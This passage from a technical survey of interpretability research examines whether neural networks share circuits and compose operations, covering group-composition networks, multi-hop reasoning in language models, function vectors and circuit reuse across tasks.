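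A high guarantee is unusually strong evidence for an explanation, because a description vague enough to fit any accurate network would not produce one. This evidence supports weak universality of the whole circuit for about half of the networks. How the units combine in the other half is still partly unexplained. The evidence for individual units is broader, since the units in all 100 networks used single representations and were constant on cosets.

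### Why training leads to single representations

Wu and colleagues describe what trained networks contain but don't explain why training produces it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, under certain conditions, training leaves each hidden unit with only one nontrivial irreducible representation (plus its mirror image, if it has a separate one).

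Each unit has three sets of weights, for a, b and the output, and each set can be split into one part per representation. Training increases a sum with one term per representation, and each term is the product of that representation's three parts. Each part therefore grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a representation that is already strong in all three sets grows fastest. The total size of the weights is fixed, so the other representations shrink. A mixture of representations can be in balance, but the balance is unstable, and training from a random start has zero probability of ending there.

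The theorem also shows that the surviving parts are matrices of rank one, the simplest possible. This gives the input weights the form uᵀρ(a)w, as in the networks that Wu and colleagues studied. But the theorem doesn't require u to come from a small set that the matrices ρ(a) permute, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

The proof relies on several simplifications. The hidden units square their input instead of using ReLU, and the network trains on every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to generalize to. The proof also replaces the real loss with an approximation that is accurate while the outputs are small. The paper shows that training under the two losses stays close for a limited time, but the theorem describes where training ends up after unlimited time. The theorem also covers only individual units. The paper separately proves that the whole network gives the right answers for many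 commutative groups, in which order doesn't matter, if the network is wide enough. For other groups, the evidence is experimental. In one experiment, the network became perfectly accurate on a noncommutative group of 21 members.

For commutative groups, the paper also shows that the representation a network learns depends on its random initial weights. If the parts of each representation start aligned and the input and output weights start at matching strengths, the initially strongest representation always dominates, and the others fade exponentially fast. The paper calls this a lottery. Each nontrivial representation is equally likely to dominate, provided that no nontrivial representation equals its own complex conjugate, which rules out addition modulo an even number.

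This gives a theoretical reason for variation between seeds, but only in individual units. A very wide network has so many units that at least some would learn each representation, so two very wide networks would use the same complete set. The differences that Chughtai and colleagues saw between networks must therefore also depend on width, weight decay or other settings that keep the number of representations small.

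The analysis of commutative groups also predicts which wrong answers should score highest. When a network combines a and b, the right answer should score 2, apart from a constant, while a combined with itself and b combined with itself should each score 1. For 4 + 7 modulo 15, the right answer is 11, and the next-highest scores should go to 8 (4 + 4) and 14 (7 + 7). These wrong answers score higher than the rest because the units square their inputs, so a network that uses ReLU may not show the same pattern.

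In the paper's experiments with S₄, a group in which order matters, more units learned the larger representations than the smaller ones. A random start gives the larger representations more weight because their matrices have more entries. In the networks of Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, the sign representation consistently appeared first, and none of the S₅ networks learned the largest representation. The training recipe, as well as the group, seems to influence which representations a network learns.

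### The order of learning in longer products

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the task from two elements to a sequence of k, so that the network has to output g₁g₂…gₖ. They analyze two-layer networks whose weights start extremely close to zero. In this setting, the networks learn one representation at a time, starting with the one that has the highest value of

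sᵏ⁺¹ / (Cn)^((k − 1)/2)

Here n is the size of the matrices, and s measures how strongly the input code expresses the representation. C is 1 if the representation can be written with real numbers and 2 otherwise.

If each group member has its own input, s is the same for every nontrivial representation, so the network learns representations with smaller matrices first. For S₃, the sign has a value of 1, while the value of the 2 × 2 representation falls from 0.71 at sequence length k = 2 to 0.25 at k = 5. Consistent with this, the delay between learning the sign and learning the 2 × 2 representation grew in experiments as k increased from 2 to 5. However, Marchetti and colleagues also changed the size of the starting weights, and in one case the learning rate, so sequence length may not explain the whole increase.

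They describe this as a form of strong universality, and suggest that Chughtai and colleagues found the pattern hard to detect because it is weak for products of two elements. The claim concerns only the order of learning under one recipe, and doesn't always determine that order. For example, the standard and sign-standard representations of S₅ have the same size, so the formula gives them the same value with this input code.

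### Associativity and depth

Two-layer networks become impractical for long sequences. To compose the whole sequence at once, the network has to isolate a term that multiplies all k inputs. For two inputs and units that square, this takes two units:

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

Multiplying k inputs takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ units if each unit raises its input to the power k. The construction by Marchetti and colleagues needs 30 units to add two numbers modulo 10, and 1,120 to add six. They trained 2,205 networks on modular addition with different widths, moduli and sequence lengths, and the results broadly followed this pattern. Networks that were too narrow often found partial solutions.

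Deeper networks can avoid this growth because composition is associative. A network can group four elements in different ways, such as

((g₁g₂)g₃)g₄ or (g₁g₂)(g₃g₄)

In the first grouping, the network composes one element at a time. A recurrent network can do this by applying the same two-input circuit repeatedly, so its width doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. In the second, the network combines neighboring pairs, then pairs of results, and so on. Each layer halves the number of elements, so k elements take about log₂ k layers. Eight elements take seven compositions in a row with the first grouping and three layers with the second.

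Marchetti and colleagues show that suitable weights exist for both methods, but they don't prove that training finds them. They have some evidence that it does for recurrent networks. When they trained these on a commutative group, the networks learned representations one at a time, and the weights that carry information from one step to the next mostly kept the representations separate, as expected from the construction. Earlier research they discuss suggests that transformers could also use another method for some groups, breaking the group into simpler parts to compose a sequence of any length with a fixed number of layers.

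Associativity thus gives networks more than one efficient way to compose the same sequence. Every grouping gives the same final answer, but the intermediate products differ. A network that works in pairs needs g₃g₄ but not g₁g₂g₃, while one that composes elements one at a time needs g₁g₂g₃ but not g₃g₄. To tell which grouping a network uses, researchers would have to find these products in its activations, change them, and check whether the answer changes to match.

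## Do language models compose two steps by computing the first?

Networks trained on group composition must compute the products missing from their training data. But a language model may have the answer to g(f(x)) in its training data. If asked for the capital of the country where Taq-i Kisra stands, it could answer Baghdad without first finding Iraq. Researchers call each step in such a chain a hop and the intermediate answer, here Iraq, the bridge. A model that reasons in writing can write down the bridge and use it in the next step, so the harder question is what happens when the model must answer immediately.

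### The compositionality gap

A model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, and Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it in newer models in October 2025:

gap = (both steps right, composite wrong) / (both steps right)

The experiments used 18 tasks. Nine chain two facts, such as a film's director and that director's year of birth. Three find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, German or French. The rest involve numbers, spelling or colors, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt gives ten input-output pairs and then a new input. It doesn't describe either step, because a description might lead the model to take the steps one at a time.

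In Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, the gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. For a wider set of models, Khandelwal and Pavlick combined four of the tasks:

| Comparison (October 2025) | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 41% | 31% |
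| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 49% | 18% |

Each increase in model size helped less than the one before. Part of the gap comes from the prompts. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it. The figures in the table therefore include both failures to combine the steps and failures to recognize from the examples which steps to take.

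How often models combine two facts also depends on the kind of bridge between them. For *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (November 2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training data. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them 80% of the time if the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time if it was a year.

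The strongest models of 2026 do much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to the top score on a set of tasks it had to answer without written reasoning. Its gains were clearest on tasks with sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how the model does it.

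Small models still do much worse on two-step questions than on single-step ones. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights in November 2026. They answered nearly every single-step question correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that combined two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), from the same month, tested models without requiring them to remember facts. Its test text gives three people's birth years, states three times that one person was born in the same year as another, and then asks for a birth year. Every model scored at least 99.1% when it could look the year up in one step, but most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing when it took two. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most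 of that advantage.

A general circuit for composition should be able to apply a known second step to any intermediate answer the model can find. Several experiments suggest that models lack such a circuit or can't always use it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they almost always failed to give "the birthday of X's friend" directly.

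Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), trained small GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four steps. The number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, and the amount of training data it needed grew exponentially. If each step uses its own layers, we would expect the number of layers to grow this way.

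### Reading a model's intermediate guesses

A transformer normally converts only the last state of its residual stream into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier states:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding. If "Iraq" ranks near the top in the middle layers and "Baghdad" ranks above it in later layers, the model probably computed the country before the capital.

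Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each word as 1 divided by its rank, so the top word gets 1 and the second gets ½. They measured step-by-step processing by the intermediate value's highest score across all layers. Llama 3 with 3 billion weights gave enough correct answers to analyze on 12 of the 18 tasks.

When the task is to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish ("bogus" → "authentic" → "auténtico"), the English antonym peaks clearly in the lens before the Spanish word appears in nearly every example. When the task is to give the birth year of a film's director (*Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942), the lens shows no sign of the director before the year in almost every example. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model does the first task step by step and the second directly.

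The model can process tasks of the same form in different ways. For example, its intermediate signals differed between "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double." Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the intermediate signal (r² = 0.22 across tasks), so direct processing doesn't mean that the model does badly.

Individual examples also seemed to fall into two groups, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, but some of this division could come from the scale. A score of at least 0.5 means that the intermediate word ranked first or second, and a score below 0.1 means that it ranked eleventh or lower. The scores in between cover only ranks 3 to 10, in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

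A missing signal is also only weak evidence that the model skipped a step. The analysis looks only for the first token of each word or name, which works better for "authentic" than for "Martin Scorsese". The model may store the bridge in a form the lens can't read. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the lens on 1,302 facts that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights knew. The lens ranked the right entity in the top ten for 78% of these facts at the point where the model states the entity, but for at most 0.1% at the position where a two-step question describes the bridge.

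The same paper found evidence that the bridge matters even there. The researchers trained models on new facts, then checked whether the activation at the bridge was closer to the original model's activation for the new entity or for the old one. With three training methods, the models correctly answered 36% to 45% of two-step questions when the activation was mostly closer to that of the new entity, and 14% to 24% otherwise. So "direct" processing is best understood as processing without a bridge that the lens can detect.

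Khandelwal and Pavlick got broadly similar results when they repeated their analysis with a second method, in which they patched an activation into a prompt of repeated tokens and checked which token the model repeated next.

Conversely, a model may not use a bridge that is visible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models found the right bridge but their higher layers often didn't use it. Khandelwal and Pavlick likewise saw clear intermediate signals in many cases where the model answered incorrectly.

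### A possible reason for skipping the bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model processes a task directly when the geometry of its embeddings already offers a shortcut. Suppose that a single vector t comes close to satisfying

embedding of x + t ≈ unembedding of g(f(x))

for every x in a task. The model could then get from input to answer with one fixed shift and would not need f(x). They estimated t from 100 examples of each task and measured how well it predicted the rest. Tasks with a good fit tended to have weak intermediate signals. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks.

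The correlation is strong, but it rests on 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the target language. It's also odd that a single shift could map films to their directors' birth years, since different films need different years. One explanation is that a film's embedding already reflects the film's period. The analysis again uses only the first token of the answer, which for a year may be just the first few digits. The film's period narrows those down without any knowledge of the director. The fit could also be good simply because the vectors for all years are similar, so a shift towards years in general comes close to each of them. To show that the geometry causes direct processing, researchers would have to change the geometry and observe a change in the processing.

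### Changing the bridge

Interventions on the bridge give stronger evidence than the lens does. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), an early study of two-hop recall, used prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's summary, it found that models resolve the two steps in different layers and at different tokens. When models fail, the suspected cause is that they find Lennon too late, which leaves few layers for finding his wife. The proposed remedy was to copy a later activation back into an earlier layer, giving the model another chance at the second step.

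Khandelwal and Pavlick's own test used pairs of tasks with the same first step. They took an activation from a run where the model was translating one word's opposite into German and patched it into a run where it was translating another word's opposite into Spanish. If the activation carries the English antonym, the model should now give the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite. That answer's score rose by 0.20, and the original answer's score fell by 0.95. The German answer's score also rose, by 0.24, so the patch carried something about the German task as well. The effects were smaller for tasks about products and companies, though still larger in examples with a visible bridge than in those without one. The test therefore supports a causal role for the bridge mainly in the antonym tasks, and even there the patch lowered the original answer's score more than it raised the predicted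 answer's.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) made it possible to follow such steps in more detail. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of interpretable features, then graphs how those features affect one another on a particular prompt. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas and on to Austin, with a separate group of features for "capital". Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that suppressing the "capital" group makes the model answer "Texas", as expected if it still found the state but no longer went on to the capital.

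The graph also includes a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so step-by-step and direct processing can contribute to the same answer. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have since rebuilt the method for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and reproduced many of the original findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A substitute may work differently from the blocks it replaces. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by tracing circuits through a model's own MLP units. According to Yavuz, they found that small sets of units encode the intermediate steps from city to state to capital, and that changing those units changes the answer.

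Yavuz extended the evidence to Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. One chain leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Yavuz recorded 12 selected MLP units while a model answered the first-step question, then patched their activations into the two-step question. With this patch, the Qwen model answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across the chains that each model could solve, the patched model's answer began with the first-step answer in 9 of 11 cases for Qwen, 9 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Patching random units never changed the preferred answer.

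This is weaker evidence for step-by-step processing than it appears. The activations came from a question whose answer was "France", so they may have made the model more likely to output "France" whether or not it had used France to reach Paris. Activations from unrelated two-step questions also removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead over the bridge, so much of the effect was general disruption. A stricter test would replace France with Italy and check whether the model answers "Rome".

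*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts, rather than decoding the activation with the final unembedding (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic reports that once the pattern for "France" is active in Claude, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent, and that such patterns causally affect multi-step reasoning. Composition requires this kind of reuse, where one intermediate value can feed several different second steps. Claude could recall simple facts without these patterns, so a direct association between a film and a year might not involve them.

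### Vectors that stand for functions

The bridge is a value, f(x). Models can also represent the function f itself. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such representations in models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They extracted the vector for a task in three steps:

1. They gave the model many prompts with examples of the task, such as words and their opposites, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
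2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1 and measured how much the right answer gained.
3. They chose the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up their average outputs for this task.

The sum is the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers makes the model perform the task on a new word without any examples. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J, the smallest model, and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures cover only words that the model got right when it had ten examples.

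Function vectors also show that the logit lens can miss information. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made similar vectors for 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, adding the vector produced correct answers even though the lens had detected no trace of them at any layer in an ordinary run. A more flexible decoder detected the answer in five of those ten.

If vectors for f and g could be combined into one for g∘f, models would have something like composition of arrows. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists of words. One of their combinations was

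(capital of last) = (copy last) + (capital of first) − (copy first)

Copying is the identity map, so "copy last" amounts to selecting the last item and leaving it unchanged. If each vector is the sum of a part for selecting an item and a part for transforming it, the parts for "first" and "copy" cancel, which leaves "last" and "capital". For "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the result should be Paris. The table compares the combined vectors with GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with ten examples, and with vectors extracted from the combined task itself:

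| Task for the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give its opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The combined vector sometimes outperformed even the examples, but it almost always failed for translation and opposites. Todd and colleagues suggest that the combinations work when the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it.

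Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, trained a vector for each task in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using ten examples, and added the vectors for "opposite" and "translate into French". With the sum, the model gave the expected word 32% of the time, compared with 55% for a vector trained on the combined task. For German, the figures were 24% and 55%. Adding the vectors for synonyms and translation worked better, at 64% for French and 60% for German. However, a word and its synonym often have the same translation, so the translation vector alone might have done nearly as well.

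A more basic limitation of a sum is that it doesn't depend on the order of its parts, while composition usually does. Adding 10 to 5 and then doubling gives 30, and doubling first gives 20, but the sum of the two vectors is the same. Something else in the model would have to determine the order. The published tests largely avoid this problem. A model has to select an item from a list before it can find that item's capital, and Khandelwal and Pavlick treat taking opposites and translating as tasks that give the same answer in either order. These results show that models can sometimes carry out two operations at once from a combined vector, but not that the vectors obey the rules of composition.

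### One form, two mechanisms

All 18 of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks have the form g(f(x)), but the same model seems to solve some of them step by step and others directly. Models therefore probably don't use a single circuit for all two-step questions. Two models could match closely on a task involving antonyms and Spanish but differ on one involving films and birth years, so any claim of universality has to specify the task.

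Khandelwal and Pavlick found the same division in five models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, which suggests that it follows a rule. In each model, 77% to 85% of examples fell into one of the two groups, and the fit of a single shift accounted for 61% to 75% of the variation between tasks. If embedding geometry determines the kind of processing, the models share a principle even where their circuits differ, as weak universality predicts. But the reciprocal-rank scale would produce some of the division in any model, and three of the five models are versions of Llama 3, which probably learned from much the same text. Similar percentages also don't show that each example falls into the same group in every model.

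Evidence on function vectors is also mixed. Nadaf found working vectors in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In Mistral, adding a vector could greatly change the logit lens output at later layers. In Llama and Gemma, it barely changed that output on the tasks where the lens had failed, although the vectors worked just as well. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that attempts to use function vectors without examples failed in Gemma 3.

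These studies do not test strong universality, because they compare models that differ in size, training data or design, rather than models that differ only in their seed. A comparison across seeds would also have to allow for variation within a single model. Yavuz examined chains where all 12 units together made the model prefer the bridge, and found that two sets with no units in common could each produce that preference in 3 of 10 chains for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

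## Are circuits for simple operations reused inside larger ones?

A model might use one copying circuit in every task that involves copying, or it might learn a separate circuit for each task. This matters for universality because a model with many separate copying circuits has no single one for other models to share. It also matters for composition because a model can build large operations out of small ones only if the circuits for the small ones work in more than one place.

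### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for reuse in a transformer with 58 million weights. They trained it on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, both alone and in combination. Six of the operations take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
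| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them or delete one. Every prompt includes the name of its operation, as in "swap A B C D". The trained model got at least 94% of the single-string prompts right, and 83% of the prompts for the hardest two-string operation.

To find a circuit, Mondorf and colleagues gave each activation in the attention and MLP outputs a switch m between 0 and 1. They then replaced the activation z with

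m·z + (1 − m)·z̄

where z̄ is its average over prompts for the operation in question. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the switches, to minimize

(difference from the full model's output) + λ × (sum of the switches)

The second term favors small circuits. During training, the researchers gradually forced each switch towards 0 or 1, and the activations whose switches ended at 1 formed the circuit.

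This method was tested on compiled networks. A tool called Tracr builds these by turning a hand-written program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The search recovered every unit in the circuits for copy, echo, reverse and swap. The echo program was right only 42% of the time, and the circuit found for it made the same mistakes. In the trained model, five searches for one operation gave identical circuits. But setting the disabled activations to zero instead of their averages gave noticeably different circuits, so finding the same circuit repeatedly doesn't mean it is the only one.

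The circuits reproduced the model's behavior well. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness as 1 minus a normalized distance between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model. Faithfulness was above 0.94 for all six single-string operations and between 0.90 and 0.99 for the other four.

### The copy circuit inside the others

The copy circuit was the smallest, with about 13% of the activations, compared with 20% for repeat and 39% for the largest circuit. Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union of 0.20 to 0.30, but the circuits for reverse, swap and shift, which all rearrange the string, overlapped more with one another, at 0.36 to 0.42.

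Intersection over union can be low even when a small circuit lies mostly inside a large one. If a circuit of 100 activations shares 80 with a circuit of 300, the score is 80/320, or 0.25, although the larger circuit contains 80% of the smaller. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit, and concluded that the copy circuit lies largely inside the others.

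Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since a circuit with 39% of all activations should contain about 39% of a random set. The single-string circuits also use the same parts of the model. In the half of the model that writes the answer, they keep few activations outside the attention blocks that read from the prompt. A fair baseline would use random sets with the same number of activations in each block.

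The circuits' behavior gives better evidence of reuse. The repeat circuit copied correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit could not repeat. This makes sense because repeating a string means copying it and then starting again. The copy circuit also kept copying when the prompt asked for a swap. Its faithfulness on swap prompts was 0.64 across all symbols, but 0.01 on the symbols where the two operations give different results.

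However, the disabled activations were fixed at their average values on copy prompts. Those averages may carry the information that the task is copying, which could keep the model copying regardless of the prompt. When Mondorf and colleagues used zeros instead, the patterns among the single-string circuits did not reappear. The one-way relation between copy and repeat may therefore depend on which values replace the disabled activations.

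### A union is not a composition

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every activation that belongs to either circuit. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits got 78% of echo prompts right, though neither circuit could do the task alone. The union of swap and reverse got 33% of shift prompts right, and the union of swap and repeat got 56% of reverse prompts right.

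Composing these operations would not give these results. Repeating doubles the length of a string and reversing preserves it, so any sequence of the two turns three symbols into 3, 6, 12 or more, while echo has to turn them into four. Swap and reverse can turn A B C D only into A B C D, D B C A, D C B A and A C B D, so they can't produce the shifted string B C D A. Swap and repeat can't reverse A B C D either, because the only four-symbol results they allow are A B C D and D B C A.

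Unions also follow different rules from composition. Shifting A B C D and then swapping gives A C D B, while swapping first gives B C A D, but the union of the two circuits contains the same activations either way. The order of the circuits did matter slightly in the experiment, because disabled activations were set to their averages on the first circuit's task. This effect doesn't represent the order in which the operations apply. Applying the repeat operation twice gives four copies of a string, but the union of the repeat circuit with itself is just the repeat circuit.

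A more likely explanation is that the prompt still contains "echo", and the full model can already echo. Adding the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit restores more of the full model, possibly including parts that echo needs. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that combining the circuits shifts the activations towards a task the model can already do. Adding an equally large random set of activations to the repeat circuit instead would show whether the reverse circuit contributes anything special.

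The circuits also don't combine like modules. The repeat circuit alone got 86% of repeat prompts right, but its union with the swap circuit got none of them right.

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, had similar trouble with a speech model. Each of their 39 circuits detected one vowel or consonant. Simple unions worked badly, because denser circuits dominated and parts that helped one circuit interfered with another. They did better by merging the circuits one matrix at a time and keeping a merge only if every circuit stayed nearly as accurate. The merged circuits transcribed two-sound syllables with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for separate circuits. But ordering the sounds, the step that most resembles composition, took place outside the merged circuits. Another circuit decided whether the vowel or the consonant came first, and a fixed template put the sounds in that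 order.

### Reuse in language models

The best-known example of reuse in a language model comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium with a task about colored objects. A typical prompt in the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 are in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly between these steps, where inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name in the first task, while a different group of heads points them towards the right object in the second.

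Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the inhibition heads could also work in the color task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time. When they forced these heads to attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads attended less to those colors, as the name circuit predicts. Accuracy reached 93.7% when they also forced a head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. The gain in accuracy is not surprising in itself, since the researchers had to specify which colors were wrong. The copying heads' response is more informative because it shows that the same connection between inhibition and copying heads works in both tasks.

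The overlap was also much lower for tasks with less in common. The circuit for completing a range of years shared 17% of its components with the name circuit and 22% with the color circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities shared 25% with each.

The exact heads may matter less in larger models. The two main tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, several of the XL model's heads did the same job in both tasks. A larger model may have more heads that can copy.

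### Larger models and more tasks

More recent studies cover many more tasks, but they mostly compare MLP units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They sorted the tasks into language and three kinds of reasoning (formal, physical and social), and selected the most important 0.1% of units for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%.

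Disabling one task's units reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5% on the rest. The pattern of overlaps was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, so the same tasks seem to share units in different models. However, these results concern broad kinds of task and don't identify a shared circuit for any one operation.

Arithmetic allows a narrower test, because the same calculation can be written in digits or in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in 13 models. The most important units for digits overlapped by 0.145 with those for English words and by 0.069 with those for Italian words. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The researchers caution that shared units do not show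 which algorithm the units carry out.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for different operations on the same input. In five models, the circuit for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 was similar to the one for calculating "two times one plus three", but not to the one for spelling out 2 * 1 + 3. They also compared two tasks that seem alike in the abstract: finding which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first and finding the innermost phrase of a sentence. Each task's circuit performed poorly on the other task, so two tasks with the same abstract structure need not share a circuit.

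Several studies find that related tasks share a small core of components, while the other components vary. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked units for arithmetic recur across symbols, code and word problems, while lower-ranked ones are increasingly specific to one format. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches on different relations between words return different sets of attention heads, but these sets repeatedly include a core that works across relations.

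### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A shared core is not necessarily a shared operation, because some components may be needed for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this by disabling circuits and comparing

(accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit)

If circuits are specific to their tasks, this gap should be large. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. Disabling the addition circuit, for example, typically hurt performance on science questions about as much as disabling the circuit for science questions did.

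In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the prompt. Removing even the components that belonged to only one of two circuits usually harmed other tasks as much as that circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where removing the components specific to it eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

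Circuits made of single MLP units were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But these circuits also varied the most from prompt to prompt. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent in the one model tested. Han and colleagues also found specific units, but they chose one set per task, so their results don't show how much the units vary from prompt to prompt.

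These results weaken the case for reuse based on overlap alone. They pose less of a problem for the work of Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads in their main comparison, found much lower overlap with other tasks, and tested how the heads interact. The study of specificity covers only six tasks and models with up to 4 billion weights. It also acknowledges that general-purpose components could be a real form of reuse. Such components would not, however, be evidence of a circuit specifically for copying.

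### Controls for a claim of reuse

If a model reverses strings with the help of its copying circuit, the circuits for reversal and copying should overlap more than those for reversal and an unrelated task with similar prompts and answers. The answers should be similar because, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out, two tasks with yes-or-no answers may share only the components that produce the answer. The circuits should also be no larger than necessary. Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for spelling out expressions could partly do calculations, but less so when the circuits included only the edges each task needed.

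Disabling the copying circuit should then harm reversal more than disabling either the unrelated circuit or a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks.

Even then, the shared parts might do different jobs in the two tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of one type of head, and these heads produced the same outputs. According to the paper, however, a head shared by different tasks often produces different outputs in each.

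It is not always clear whether a component does the same job in two tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave two models a list of facts and asked about either the first or the second. Changing an early activation made both models answer about the other fact on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. On prompts about the first fact, the change also made a later head that had responded mainly to that fact respond almost entirely to the second. One could say that the head's role had changed, or that it was still reading the requested fact but with a different input. If string reversal reuses a copying circuit, patching a different symbol into the shared heads should change both the copied symbol in the copying task and the corresponding symbol of the reversed string in the reversal task.

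The string-editing study has no unrelated task for comparison, because all ten of its operations move symbols from the prompt to the answer. The copy circuit may lie inside the others because they reuse copying, or because every operation in that model needs the same components to read the prompt and write symbols.

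## What does category theory add to the question?

Much of the disagreement over universality is about what has to match before two networks count as sharing a circuit. Category theory has standard ways to define such a match. A functor translates one category into another, and a natural transformation consistently converts one functor into another.

### Functors and natural transformations

A functor F assigns an object of the second category to every object of the first, and an arrow to every arrow, so that identity and composition carry over:

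F(id) = id and F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f)

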